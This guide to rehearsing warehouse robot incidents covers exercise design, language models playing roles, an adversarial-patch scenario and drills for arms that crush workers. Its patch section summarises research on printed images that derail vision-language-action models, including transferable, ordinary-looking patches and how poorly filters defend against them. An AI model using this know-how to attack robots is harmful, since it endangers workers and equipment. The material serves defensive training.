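The inject at minute 70 jumps ahead nine days, because an exercise that covered only the first two hours of an incident would test little beyond the first question. Vykopal and colleagues point out that injects let a group explore an incident lasting weeks within a few hours.

The facilitator can then ask the operations manager to name real employees for tomorrow's shift. This may reveal that only five people know where the parts are, too few for a plan to "pick orders by hand". If the team wants to run version 4.1 instead, the supplier can announce that it will stop supporting that version at the end of the month.

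The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that a company may struggle to contain an attack on an AI system without disabling functions it needs. In a good exercise, the company works out how long it could manage without them. If it could manage for only three days and an investigation could take three weeks, it needs a better plan or another way to perform those functions.

### Stopping the system or watching it

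Brennen's list of topics for an AI response policy includes "surveillance vs. interdiction", the choice between watching a system to learn more and stopping it. Security teams face the same choice in ordinary break-ins, because if they shut out an intruder at once, they may never learn which other machines he controls. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, revoking the misused credential would stop the harm but destroy a lead, so the players have to decide whether stopping the harm or preserving the lead comes first.

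Stopping a faulty model can make the investigation harder, because a fault that appears once in 40 attempts is difficult to study when the robot arms are standing still. But a running arm could crush someone's hand, so the warehouse should keep one running for study only if nobody can get within its reach.

The team could also choose an option in between, such as stopping eleven arms and letting arm 3 move boxes behind a locked barrier while cameras record it. If the team suspects an intruder, it would also have to consider disconnecting the arm from the network, which might alert the intruder.

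The facilitator should give each choice a drawback. Otherwise, players can choose the cautious option every time without having to defend it to the sales manager. For example, if the team leaves all the arms running, arm 9 drops a box where a worker was standing a minute earlier. If the team stops them all, the supplier reports that it cannot reproduce the fault from the logs.

### When to move to a functional exercise

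FEMA recommends a discussion for reviewing a new plan, and an operations-based exercise for assessing whether people can carry it out. The warehouse should therefore stay with tabletop exercises while its staff disagree about who may stop the arms. Once they have settled that and completed the fixes, another discussion would add little, and the warehouse should run an operations-based exercise to test whether the passwords and phone numbers work.

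The first functional exercise can be small. On a Sunday, with nobody near the arms, the shift supervisor presses arm 7's emergency stop, an engineer downloads the log, and someone calls the supplier's night line. The measure "minutes to the first stop order" now includes the time it takes to find the supervisor, and "share of requested logs produced" is calculated from actual files.

Advice on planning time varies widely. ENISA estimates the months of preparation as 6 + (D × C × S) / E, where D is the length of the exercise in days. C (complexity), S (the number of groups involved) and E (the planners' experience) are rated from 1 to 5. A half-day tabletop exercise with C = 2, S = 2 and E = 1 would take eight months to prepare. Yet a table in the same guide gives four to eight weeks for a tabletop exercise and at least 32 weeks for a full operational one. SANS, which trains security staff,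 considers two to five days of planning enough for a useful tabletop exercise. The formula seems designed for large exercises with many organizations, and a single warehouse could reasonably allow a few weeks.

### Exercise software and model-played roles

Software can deliver the injects and record the players' decisions, and language models can play people who are not in the room. The recent studies come from universities and concern cyberattacks, so they offer only indirect evidence about how engineers would respond to a faulty robot.

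Vykopal and colleagues ran 25 exercises on the INJECT Exercise Platform between October 2024 and March 2026. The software can send an inject when a team reaches a certain point, so a slow team does not fall behind the script. It also logs what each team did and when. Some exercises stalled because trainees missed an action the designer thought was obvious. The platform let less experienced facilitators run a session, but they still had to tell whether a quiet group was thinking or stuck. Language models helped with limited tasks such as rewriting emails in a character's voice, but not with deciding what the exercise should achieve.

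These lessons come from questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, with no comparison to paper exercises. The total of 743 participants probably counts many students more than once, since 444 of them come from four kinds of exercise in what appears to be the same course.

*EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson et al., 2026) used a language model to play five coworkers, including a network specialist and an incident lead. A conventional program generated the facts that each coworker knew, and the model put them into words. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing whether an alert was a real attack. Generating the facts separately is useful for any exercise with a hidden cause, because the planners control the facts while players can ask whatever they like. Some students still received vague or inconsistent answers.

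Fifty students took the same test before and after the 90-minute session, and their average score rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10. Most of the improvement came from 19 postgraduates in information security, whose average rose from 6.00 to 7.95. There was no comparison group, and seeing the same questions twice may have raised scores. Confidence rose in all three groups of students, most of all among the 11 management students, whose test scores barely changed. This mismatch is a good reason not to judge an exercise by how prepared people feel afterwards.

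*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) provides much weaker evidence. Four graduate students played a digital version of a cybersecurity card game with language models as teammates. All four answered the three quiz questions correctly, but they took the quiz only after playing, so nobody can tell whether they learned anything. They preferred the digital version to the cards for preparing for a job interview, but the survey had told them that the card game was designed for groups and needed a facilitator. Anwar and Liu also cite an earlier project in which language models played without people and uncovered the complete attack in up to 36% of games, though newer models would probably do better.

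In the warehouse exercise, a language model could play the supplier's support desk. The planners would give it the version numbers, the time of the update and the offer to restore the old version, but not the ground truth, so that it could not reveal the cause. The facilitator should still read each reply before the players do, because the model might invent a log. For a single team, it may be simpler to have a colleague play the supplier from a page of notes.

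## How can a team rehearse an adversarial-patch attack on a robot?

A patch-attack exercise needs the same elements as the exercise about falling boxes: a hidden ground truth, timed injects, and early evidence that fits several causes. It is also harder to investigate because the main suspected cause is a piece of paper. Anyone could have put it up for an innocent reason, and somebody will want to tear it down before anyone has photographed it.

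### How a printed image can disturb a robot

A vision-language-action model produces the robot's next small movement, or batch of movements, from each new camera image. It divides the image into squares and gives each one an attention weight, which affects how much that square influences the movement. If the instruction is to pick up a hose, the squares showing the hose and the gripper should get most of the weight.

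*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that attention concentrated on the adversarial patch instead of the objects that mattered for the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts but treats them as a sign of disturbance, not as proof of what caused the bad movements. When the patch first appeared in that paper's simulation, most movements pointed 30 to 60 degrees away from the normal direction.

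The cycle then compounds the error. If the gripper moves two centimetres too far left, the next image shows it in an unusual place, and the model has to continue from there. The robot can still fail after the patch is removed. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a simulated patch about two seconds after it began to affect the robot's movements. Only 36.2% of the runs then completed the task, compared with 95.7% after a random pattern of the same size in the same place. No object had left the workspace, and the failed runs ran out of time, so some might have recovered eventually.

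### From photographs to robot arms

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) traces adversarial patches to a 2017 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues on image classifiers. Other researchers made adversarial patterns work as physical objects under changing viewing conditions. In 2025, Taowen Wang and colleagues applied patches to vision-language-action models. According to *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), these patches raised the failure rate to as much as 100% in simulation, and more than 43% of the attacks on a real robot succeeded.

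Later work reduced what an attacker needs. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single patch designed to work on robot models that weren't used to make it. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study needs some access to the model but sees only the beginning of a task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that look like ordinary pictures, and one version of the attack requires only the movements that the model produces. Responders therefore can't rule out a patch just because the picture looks ordinary or the supplier keeps the model's inner workings secret.

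### Measured effects of designed and random patches

Wang and colleagues printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it facing the overhead camera of a real robot arm. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. Zhang and colleagues varied the camera's viewpoint and distance, and a patch still cut average success on their arm from 72% to 23% in 100 trials per condition.

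Patterns not designed to cause errors can also do harm. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed designed patches and random patterns of the same size near the object a simulated robot had to handle. Their two patch designs gave similar results, and the table shows one of them. Each figure is the average success rate over 400 runs.

| Robot model | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
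|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

Liu and colleagues designed the patch using FastWAM and applied it unchanged to the other four models. The random pattern barely affected LaWAM but reduced FastWAM's successes by a third. On FastWAM's longest tasks, it cut the success rate from 93% to 42%. In simulations by Han and colleagues, an ordinary picture also raised one model's average failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

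A robot failure beside a sticker does not prove an attack, because ordinary labels can also disturb robots. If a warehouse has 500 labels in view of its robots' cameras and one in 50 happens to disturb a robot, ten labels would cause trouble before anyone planted a patch.

All of these measurements come from simulators and laboratory arms. Whether anyone outside research has used a patch against a working robot remains an open question. A lack of reports would be weak evidence that no one has, because a worker who finds an odd sticker may peel it off without reporting it.

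### The warehouse scenario

The exercise uses the same invented warehouse with twelve robot arms. Arm 5 now picks loose brake hoses from an open bin and lays them in a tray. Hoses are hard to grip, so the arm normally places only 72% of them on the first attempt and retries the rest.

In the exercise's ground truth, a visitor stuck an adversarial patch to the shelf right behind the bin on Wednesday evening. The patch is 18 centimetres square and looks like a holiday photograph. With it in view, arm 5 places only 12% of the hoses at the first attempt. The planners took both percentages from Wang and colleagues' bottle task. The camera lens is also dirty, the supplier has just updated the model, and an electrician has changed the lamps, but none of these caused the drops.

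The session begins on Thursday morning:

| Minute | What players learn | Decision | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm 5 has dropped six hoses in ten minutes and once swung wide of the bin. Nobody is hurt. | Should arm 5 keep running? | No. The shift supervisor stops it, keeps people out of its reach and has someone watch the other eleven. |
| 8 | A technician finds a greasy smear on arm 5's camera lens and is about to wipe it off. | Should she clean it now? | She first photographs the lens, and an engineer saves the camera's images. The arm stays stopped after she cleans it. |
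| 15 | The supplier updated the model on all twelve arms at two in the morning. The other eleven are working normally. | Should the warehouse ask for the old version back? | Not yet. It asks the supplier what changed and keeps the update on the list of possible causes. |
| 25 | An electrician fitted brighter lamps above arm 5 last night. | What should the team test first? | It starts with whatever is different about arm 5 and changes one thing at a time. |
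| 35 | A worker points out an unfamiliar picture behind the bin. A packaging firm handed out promotional stickers on Monday. | Should someone tear it down? | Only after photographing it in place. The team also checks the other eleven work areas for similar pictures. |
| 50 | In trials, arm 5 places two hoses out of ten with the picture up and eight out of ten without it. | Should the incident lead declare an attack? | No. The picture probably affects the arm, but nobody knows who put it there or why. |
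| 65 | A worker has posted about "hacked robots", and a customer asks whether its order is safe. | What should the company tell the customer? | One arm has stopped, the company is investigating an object found near it, and the order will ship at a stated time. |
| 80 | It is now Friday. The supplier has tested the saved images and found that the picture changes the model's movements far more than ordinary labels of the same size. It offers an image filter. | Should arm 5 restart, and should the company report an attack? | It restarts without the picture, after trials in a cleared area. The company reports a suspected attack and asks how well the filter works. |

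At minute 8, many groups will want to clean the lens and restart. If the technician wipes the lens while a colleague tidies the shelf, and the arm then works, nobody will know which action fixed it.

The other eleven arms are useful evidence at minute 15 because they run the same new version, so the update alone is an unlikely cause. The update stays on the list, since it could still matter in combination with something found only at arm 5.

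Players should also ask where arm 5 fails. Liu and colleagues placed a patch beneath the second of two objects that a simulated robot had to move. In 265 of the 293 failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly. If arm 5 handles hoses badly at the bin but moves normally elsewhere, they should look closely at whatever is near the bin, including the picture and any glare from the new lamps.

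The engineers will need the photograph from minute 35 to put the picture back in exactly the same place for the trials. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the designed patch cut FastWAM's success rate to 32.5% when it was near the object, but only to between 73% and 86% at other places on the table. The photograph should include a ruler and show the picture from the robot camera's position. Whoever takes the picture down should put it in an envelope and start its chain-of-custody record.

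The security manager may want to leave the picture up and film the shelf, in case the person who put it there returns. That is reasonable while arm 5 is stopped, since the picture is out of the other arms' view. Leaving it up also delays the trials, so the operations manager should have to say how long the warehouse can manage with eleven arms.

The supplier's reply at minute 80 makes an attack a much more likely explanation, because it compares the picture with ordinary labels. It does not identify a culprit, since a worker might have found the picture online and printed it without knowing what it does. The team should ask to see the comparison, because the supplier has a stake in the answer.

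The planners should write another version in which the picture is one of the packaging firm's stickers and disturbs the model by accident. The exercise stays the same until minute 65, when the supplier reports that other stickers from the same batch have the same effect. A team that had announced an attack at minute 50 would then have to retract that claim.

### A ten-trial test of the picture

If nobody proposes a trial by minute 45, a technician played by the facilitator can suggest one. The players only plan the trials, and the facilitator reads out the results. A good plan would look like this:

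1. Clear the area and keep everyone out of the arm's reach.
2. Agree what counts as success, such as a hose in the tray at the first attempt.
3. Run ten trials with the picture in its original place and ten without it, in a shuffled order.
4. Before each trial, return the arm to its starting position and arrange the hoses in the same way.
5. Change nothing else, including the lamps, the lens and the model version.

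The order of the trials matters because other conditions may change during the test. If the engineers ran all ten trials with the picture before any without it, and the sun moved off the camera in between, they might credit the improvement to removing the picture.

Resetting the scene matters because, given what Wu and colleagues found, an engineer who takes the picture down mid-task may see the arm keep failing and wrongly conclude that the picture was harmless. In Han and colleagues' demonstration on a real arm, by contrast, the arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed its task when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. The arm could probably resume because the patch had frozen it, so it had not moved anything into an awkward position.

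The team can work out in advance what a low score would mean. If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the probability of three or fewer successes in ten is:

P = (1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8 + 120p³(1 − p)^7

The four terms are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes. They add up to about 0.7% at the normal success rate of 72%, and about 98% at the patched rate of 12%. A score of three or fewer would therefore be very unlikely if the picture had no effect, and almost certain if it had the effect that Wang and colleagues measured.

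These figures depend on the normal success rate being right. Wang and colleagues' 72% comes from only 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be 60%, and three or fewer successes in ten trials would then happen by chance about 5% of the time. This is one reason to run ten trials without the picture on the same day instead of relying on old records. If the arm succeeded in ten of the combined 20 trials and the picture made no difference, two or fewer of those successes would fall in the trials with the picture only about 1.2% of the time.

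The trials can give good evidence that the picture affects the robot, but they cannot show intent, and they are poor at distinguishing an attack from a harmless label that happens to disrupt the robot. A harmless label might cut success to 42%, as the random pattern did on FastWAM's longest tasks. At that rate, about a third of ten-trial tests would produce three or fewer successes. The scenario's score of two out of ten is about 260 times as likely at a success rate of 12% as at 72%, but only 2.3 times as likely at 12% as at 42%.

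The engineers could add ten trials with an ordinary label of the same size in the same place. If the arm did much better with that label, the picture would look more suspicious. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as security video, the visitor list or copies of the same picture beside other arms.

The trials need a cleared area because the engineers are trying to make the arm fail, and nobody can predict where it will swing. At a task success rate of 12%, they should expect almost nine failures in ten trials. Han and colleagues' printed patch made a real arm freeze in some runs and move forward wrongly in others. A camera can film the gripper so that nobody has to stand close to the arm.

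### What current defences can do

The filter that the supplier offers at minute 80 may not help much. In simulation, Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred every image before the model received it. The average failure rate under attack was 79.2% with compression, 80.2% with blurring, and 81.0% with neither.

Zhu and colleagues' more elaborate method edits suspicious parts of the image and uses the model's responses to choose between the edits. Against one type of attack, it raised the robot's success rate in simulation from 0% to 52.92%, so almost half the runs still failed. It also takes an average of 548.9 milliseconds per control step, which allows fewer than two steps a second.

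Horiba and colleagues trained a detector to recognize signs of a patch in the model's internal state. It caught 82% to 85% of cases with a patch and raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases without one. When the detector raised an alarm, their method suppressed part of the model's internal signal, but this only increased the success rate in simulation from 26.0% to 32.4% at best. A warehouse might do better to stop the arm instead. If the detector checked one image a second, even the lower of the two measured false-alarm rates, 0.39%, would produce about 14 false alarms an hour, so the warehouse would probably want several alarms in a row before stopping the arm.

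Another kind of check uses the robot's joint sensors. The method in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the model's view of the scene with the arm's position according to those sensors. If the two disagree by more than a set amount, the method masks the most suspicious parts of the image.

Zhang and colleagues report the best recovery on a real arm. They retrained the part of the model that processes images, which raised average success under attack from 23% to 65%, close to the original model's 72% without a patch. In simulation, they also made new patches against the retrained model, which is a harder test than reusing old ones. It still failed 56.8% of the longest tasks, compared with 46.6% without a patch. Retraining also removed most of the harm from random patterns, cutting the average failure rate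 from 49.5% to 24.6%. This would help a warehouse with many labels even if nobody attacked it.

The method in *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the movements that the model would make. If the movements agree closely enough, the chosen one is mathematically guaranteed to be close to what the model would have done with the patch hidden. The guarantee applies only to patches below a set size, and it covers the movement, not the success of the task. A real robot arm succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with one, and 60% with a patch and the defence. Only 30% of the runs both succeeded and kept the guarantee throughout. Each condition had ten trials, so the improvement from 40% to 60% is a difference of two trials and could easily be chance.

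The players should therefore ask the supplier whether it tested its filter on a real arm, how often the arm succeeded with and without a patch, and how much the filter slows each movement. In the meantime, the warehouse could keep a list of approved labels and photograph each arm's work area at the start of every shift, so that staff notice a new picture in the cameras' view before an arm starts dropping parts.

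## How can a team rehearse a robot that moves unexpectedly?

An adversarial patch can make a robot move unexpectedly, but the accidents that regulators have investigated tend to have more ordinary causes, such as a worker restarting a machine without seeing the colleague inside it. A team can take much of its scenario from these cases.

### Deaths in robot cells

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, the enclosed area around a group of robots, to adjust a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* repeats the account of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The worker wanted to watch the equipment run to confirm the repair, and told the operator to restart it. Three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area,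 and the robot came down and crushed the worker's head against a fixture.

OSHA reports no malfunction in its summary, so the robot was probably running the cycle that the worker had asked for. The motion was still unexpected, because the person beside the robot didn't foresee it. OSHA warns inspectors in its technical manual that robot programs are often complex and that some movements happen so rarely that they surprise people. A vision-language-action model is even harder to predict, because it follows no fixed sequence of movements.

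A death at Ajin, a car-parts maker in Alabama, is much better documented. The *Decision and Order* from OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA penalties, includes a timeline from a security camera. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one cell, and several employees went in, including two supervisors. About 80 seconds after the group had gathered at the cell, a 20-year-old machine operator followed them in. A robot arm started up and crushed her against another machine while she stood a foot and a half from her supervisor. She died the next day.

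Ajin's written seven-step procedure for entering a cell required everyone to hang a personal lock on the open gate so that the robots couldn't start, but nobody had done so. In the 15 minutes before the accident, the camera recorded five other entries without locks, each with a supervisor present. Managers had received email warnings about the problem in 2014, 2015 and six weeks before the death. Investigators could see from the video within days or weeks that the locks were missing, but Ajin didn't admit until a 2020 plea agreement that the machinery could not have started if the employees had followed the procedure.

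An ordinary reset led to a third death on 2 December 2024. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to clean another sensor. A co-worker then reset the machine from the control panel, unaware that he was still inside.

All three workers had gone in because of a sensor. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" also include someone who broke a leg in August 2020 while adjusting a sensor. Cleaning a sensor takes a minute, so people are tempted to skip locking out the robot. The list has 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them deaths, including one from natural causes. It can't show how often robots hurt people, because minor injuries rarely reach OSHA, but it suggests that a sensor fault is a realistic way to begin an exercise.

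### Humanoids among the public

Humanoid robots have produced a different kind of incident, in which the robot performs a programmed routine too close to people. In early 2026, one knocked plates and chopsticks off a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, and staff had to restrain it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee said someone had accidentally activated a more vigorous dance. *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (ABC7 News, 2026) also reports that employees blamed human error.

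Haidilao later added that the robot was in a tight space because a customer had asked for it to come closer. The two explanations are compatible, but both came from the restaurant's side weeks after the event. During the incident, the staff needed a way to stop the robot. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn't go rogue* describes the video as showing several employees wrestling with the machine while another seemed to be trying to stop it with a phone.

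Two worse incidents involved children. In June 2026, a humanoid robot doing martial arts moves kicked a boy in Xinjiang, China. The AI Incident Database lists the exact cause as not established and notes reports that there were no clear barriers. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes a similar kick at a science museum in Xiangyang that caused a five-year-old girl to lose four teeth. The museum's operator settled with her family.

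### Stopping a robot and isolating it

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the motors powered while they bring the machine to a halt, and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1. A protective stop may also use category 2 if the safety system keeps checking that the robot is still. Safety engineers treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, because it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

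Neither kind of stop makes it safe to climb in beside a robot. The entrance sensors in the 2024 case worked, and the robot stopped, but one press of a button started it again. Before anyone enters, someone has to isolate the robot by disconnecting its energy supply and locking the switch or gate so that nobody can reconnect it. Each person who enters adds a lock and keeps the key. If four people go in and three come out, the fourth lock still prevents a restart. Whoever isolates the robot also has to deal with stored energy, which OSHA says can remain in springs, capacitors and pressurized cylinders after the power is off.

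The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that integrate robots into a workplace. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) dates the current edition to February 2025, after nearly eight years of work. That edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people.

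*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the one from 2011. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and obliges manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. Part 1 now defines 81 terms instead of 38. One of the new terms is "span of control", the set of machines that a control device affects. Warehouse staff should know the span of control of every button, because under pressure it is easy to misjudge a stop button that halts one arm or a reset button that releases three.

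The new edition also distinguishes two kinds of contact. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, explains that in transient contact the robot pushes a body part that can move away, while in quasi-static contact it clamps the body part in place. The standard limits force and pressure for both, but a clamped person also needs someone to release them.

### Why a humanoid needs power to stop safely

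Cutting the power is usually a good way to stop a robot arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", since safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless.

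Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell for a small humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. If someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless command and the robot stands still while keeping its balance. It also stands still if the connection fails. In either case, it can resume only after an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop.

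They could assess the sensors and the controller with existing standards, but not the robot's response to the command, because that depends on balancing software running on a computer with no safety rating. They tentatively compare the balanced stop to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a closer match if the robot stays powered to remain standing, but an emergency stop is not allowed to be category 2.

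ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", was still a committee draft in June 2026. Manufacturers have meanwhile tried to make robots' posture safer. Agility Robotics unveiled its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it can stop or sit when people come near. Earlier models had to work behind barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but kneeling takes time and may surprise people nearby.

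The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO 10218 excludes service robots that interact with the public. So neither would cover the restaurant or the museum, and their operators would need other standards, such as ISO 13482.

### How much distance a stop needs

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the robot then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds. The gap between them has to cover three movements:

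- The person keeps walking for the full 0.5 seconds: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.
- The robot continues at full speed until the system reacts: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m.
- The robot brakes at an average of half its speed: 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 m.

The total is 1.1 metres. If the system relied on someone pressing a button after 1.5 seconds, the distances would be much longer:

| | Automatic stop after 0.1 s | Button pressed after 1.5 s |
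|---|---|---|
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.1 m | 1.5 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Robot's total movement | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| Person's movement | 0.8 m | 3.04 m |
| Gap needed | 1.1 m | 4.74 m |

The method matches the formula in ISO/TS 15066, which according to Hartmann and colleagues is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also models the robot as holding its speed during the reaction time and then slowing at a constant rate. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains and similar sensors, also multiplies 1.6 metres per second by the total stopping time. That calculation alone gives only the first 0.8 metres, because it leaves out any movement of the dangerous machine.

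The full formula adds allowances for how far a body part can reach before the sensor detects it and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), these add up to 0.12 metres for a small laboratory arm, which would raise the gap here to 1.22 metres. A floor-level scanner that detects only legs would need a much larger allowance, because a person can reach well beyond their feet.

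If a heavy box lengthened the braking time from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the gap would grow from 1.1 to 1.52 metres before allowances. The warehouse should therefore measure braking time with the heaviest load its arms carry.

Rehearsal cannot protect a technician who is already working 40 centimetres from an arm. At 1.0 metre per second, the arm would reach her in 0.4 seconds, before anyone could press a stop button. Isolation or an automatic stop has to prevent the first blow, but a drill can test what people do next.

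### The warehouse scenario

The exercise uses the same invented warehouse with twelve robot arms. In the ground truth, a technician walks up to arm 8 to clean a sensor, and the arm makes a protective stop. She doesn't lock the power switch because the job takes only a minute. She kneels behind the arm, where the safety scanner can't detect her.

A colleague at the control panel sees that arm 8 is waiting for a reset. He can't see anyone, so he presses the button, which also releases arms 7 and 9. Arm 8 resumes its last instruction, which was to fetch a box from the shelf where she is kneeling. The model has not failed, and there is no patch or intruder. The same blind spot exists behind all twelve arms.

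| Minute | What players learn | Decision | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm 8 has swung round and pinned a technician against the shelf. She is conscious. | Who stops the arm? | The nearest person presses arm 8's emergency stop without asking anyone. Another calls an ambulance. |
| 2 | The arm has stopped but still presses on her chest. A colleague picks up the handheld control to drive it back. | How will they free her? | They follow the release procedure for that arm and keep its motors off unless the procedure says otherwise. |
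| 4 | A rescuer pushes a tray aside. Arm 9, right behind him, twitches and stops. | Which arms should they stop? | All twelve. They also isolate every arm that can reach the rescuers. |
| 15 | The technician is free and on her way to hospital. A mechanic says that arm 8's brake was noisy on Monday. | Is the brake to blame? | It might be, but a noisy brake on arm 8 wouldn't explain arm 9. Nobody moves either arm yet. |
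| 30 | The operations manager wants to restart the ten arms that did nothing wrong. A truck leaves at four. | Who may authorize that? | Only the person named in the plan, who refuses because nobody knows why two arms moved. |
| 50 | The colleague at the panel says that he reset arms 7 to 9 just before the accident. | Can the ten arms restart now? | Not yet. The reset probably explains both movements, but someone could be standing unseen behind any of the arms. |
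| 65 | It is the next morning. An engineer proposes a mirror and a new rule for resets. | Is that enough? | No. A mirror depends on someone looking. The arms need sensors that cover the blind spot, or a gate that people lock open. |

At minute 50, many groups will think they have solved the case and may blame the colleague. The facilitator can ask what the colleague could see from the panel and how he was supposed to know someone was behind the arm. Just telling him to be more careful doesn't remove the blind spot.

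The planners could base a second version on the 2018 death. In it, the technician asks for a restart so she can watch the repair, the arm works normally twice, and she steps closer during the third cycle. Nobody has reset anything by mistake, so the players have to decide where an observer may stand and who may send her away.

### Freeing a trapped person

Rescue deserves more time in the exercise than most groups will want to give it, because stopping a robot does not release the person it has trapped. In 1984, a robot in Michigan pinned a 34-year-old man against a steel pole. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), from the US public health agency CDC, reports that the robot stalled but kept pressing on him. According to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, his colleagues found him about 15 minutes after he entered the robot's working area.

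The obvious way to free someone, moving the robot, may also fail. In Michigan State University's *Case 318*, a transfer robot pinned a 38-year-old technician against a parts rack. His co-workers could not move the robot with its teach pendant, a handheld controller, so they unbolted the rack from the floor and pulled it away. He was declared dead at the scene.

At minute 2, the players should name a second method in case the first doesn't work. Many arms have a manual brake release, but a heavy arm may drop when the brakes release, so the rescuers have to support it first. Driving the arm back under power is risky because a wrong command could press it harder against the technician. The warehouse should get the arm maker's instructions before the exercise and ask the local ambulance service when staff should wait for a crew.

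### Stopping all twelve arms

The twitch at minute 4 tests whether the players think about the rescuers. In another case from Michigan State University, a worker dealing with a fault in one robot cell stepped over a lowered safety door into the next, carrying the first cell's teach pendant, and died between two robots there. That cell's safety gate was still closed, so she had not opened it to stop the robots. People running to help a colleague could easily take a similar shortcut.

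If the group hesitates, the facilitator can ask what the team would lose by stopping everything. The answer should cover physical hazards as well as late orders. For example, some grippers hold boxes with suction and may drop them when the power goes off. Warehouse staff need to find out whether theirs do this before anyone has to stop twelve loaded arms with rescuers standing among them.

### Who may restart the arms

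The plan should name one person on each shift who may authorize a restart, and that person should not be responsible for getting orders out. The operations manager can explain what the delay will cost but should not be able to overrule the decision. A serious injury may start legal reporting deadlines, and inspectors may want the arm left as it is.

Before any arm restarts, these conditions should hold:

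- The team has accounted for everyone by name, and each person has removed their own lock.
- The person at the panel can see the whole area that the reset affects, or has a colleague checking the parts that are out of sight.
- The team has either fixed the cause or made sure that it can't hurt anyone, and has checked the other arms for the same problem.
- Engineers have saved the logs and any data from event recorders.
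- The arm makes its first movements slowly, with nobody in reach.

A few normal cycles should not persuade anyone to drop these precautions. In 2018, the robots had completed two.

### What needs a physical drill

At Ajin, anyone could have read out the seven steps, so a tabletop exercise might have suggested that the procedure was working. Several parts of the scenario need a rehearsal on the floor:

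| Part | What a discussion can settle | What a physical drill can show |
|---|---|---|
| First stop | Anyone may press the button | How long it takes from each workplace, and which arms stop |
| Rescue | Which method to try first | Whether staff can find the tools and support the arm |
| Stopping all twelve | Who may order it | Whether every arm stops, and whether any drops its box |
| Isolation | Everyone uses a personal lock | Whether people still do so when a colleague is calling for help |
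| Restart | Who gives permission | Whether the person at the panel can see behind each arm |

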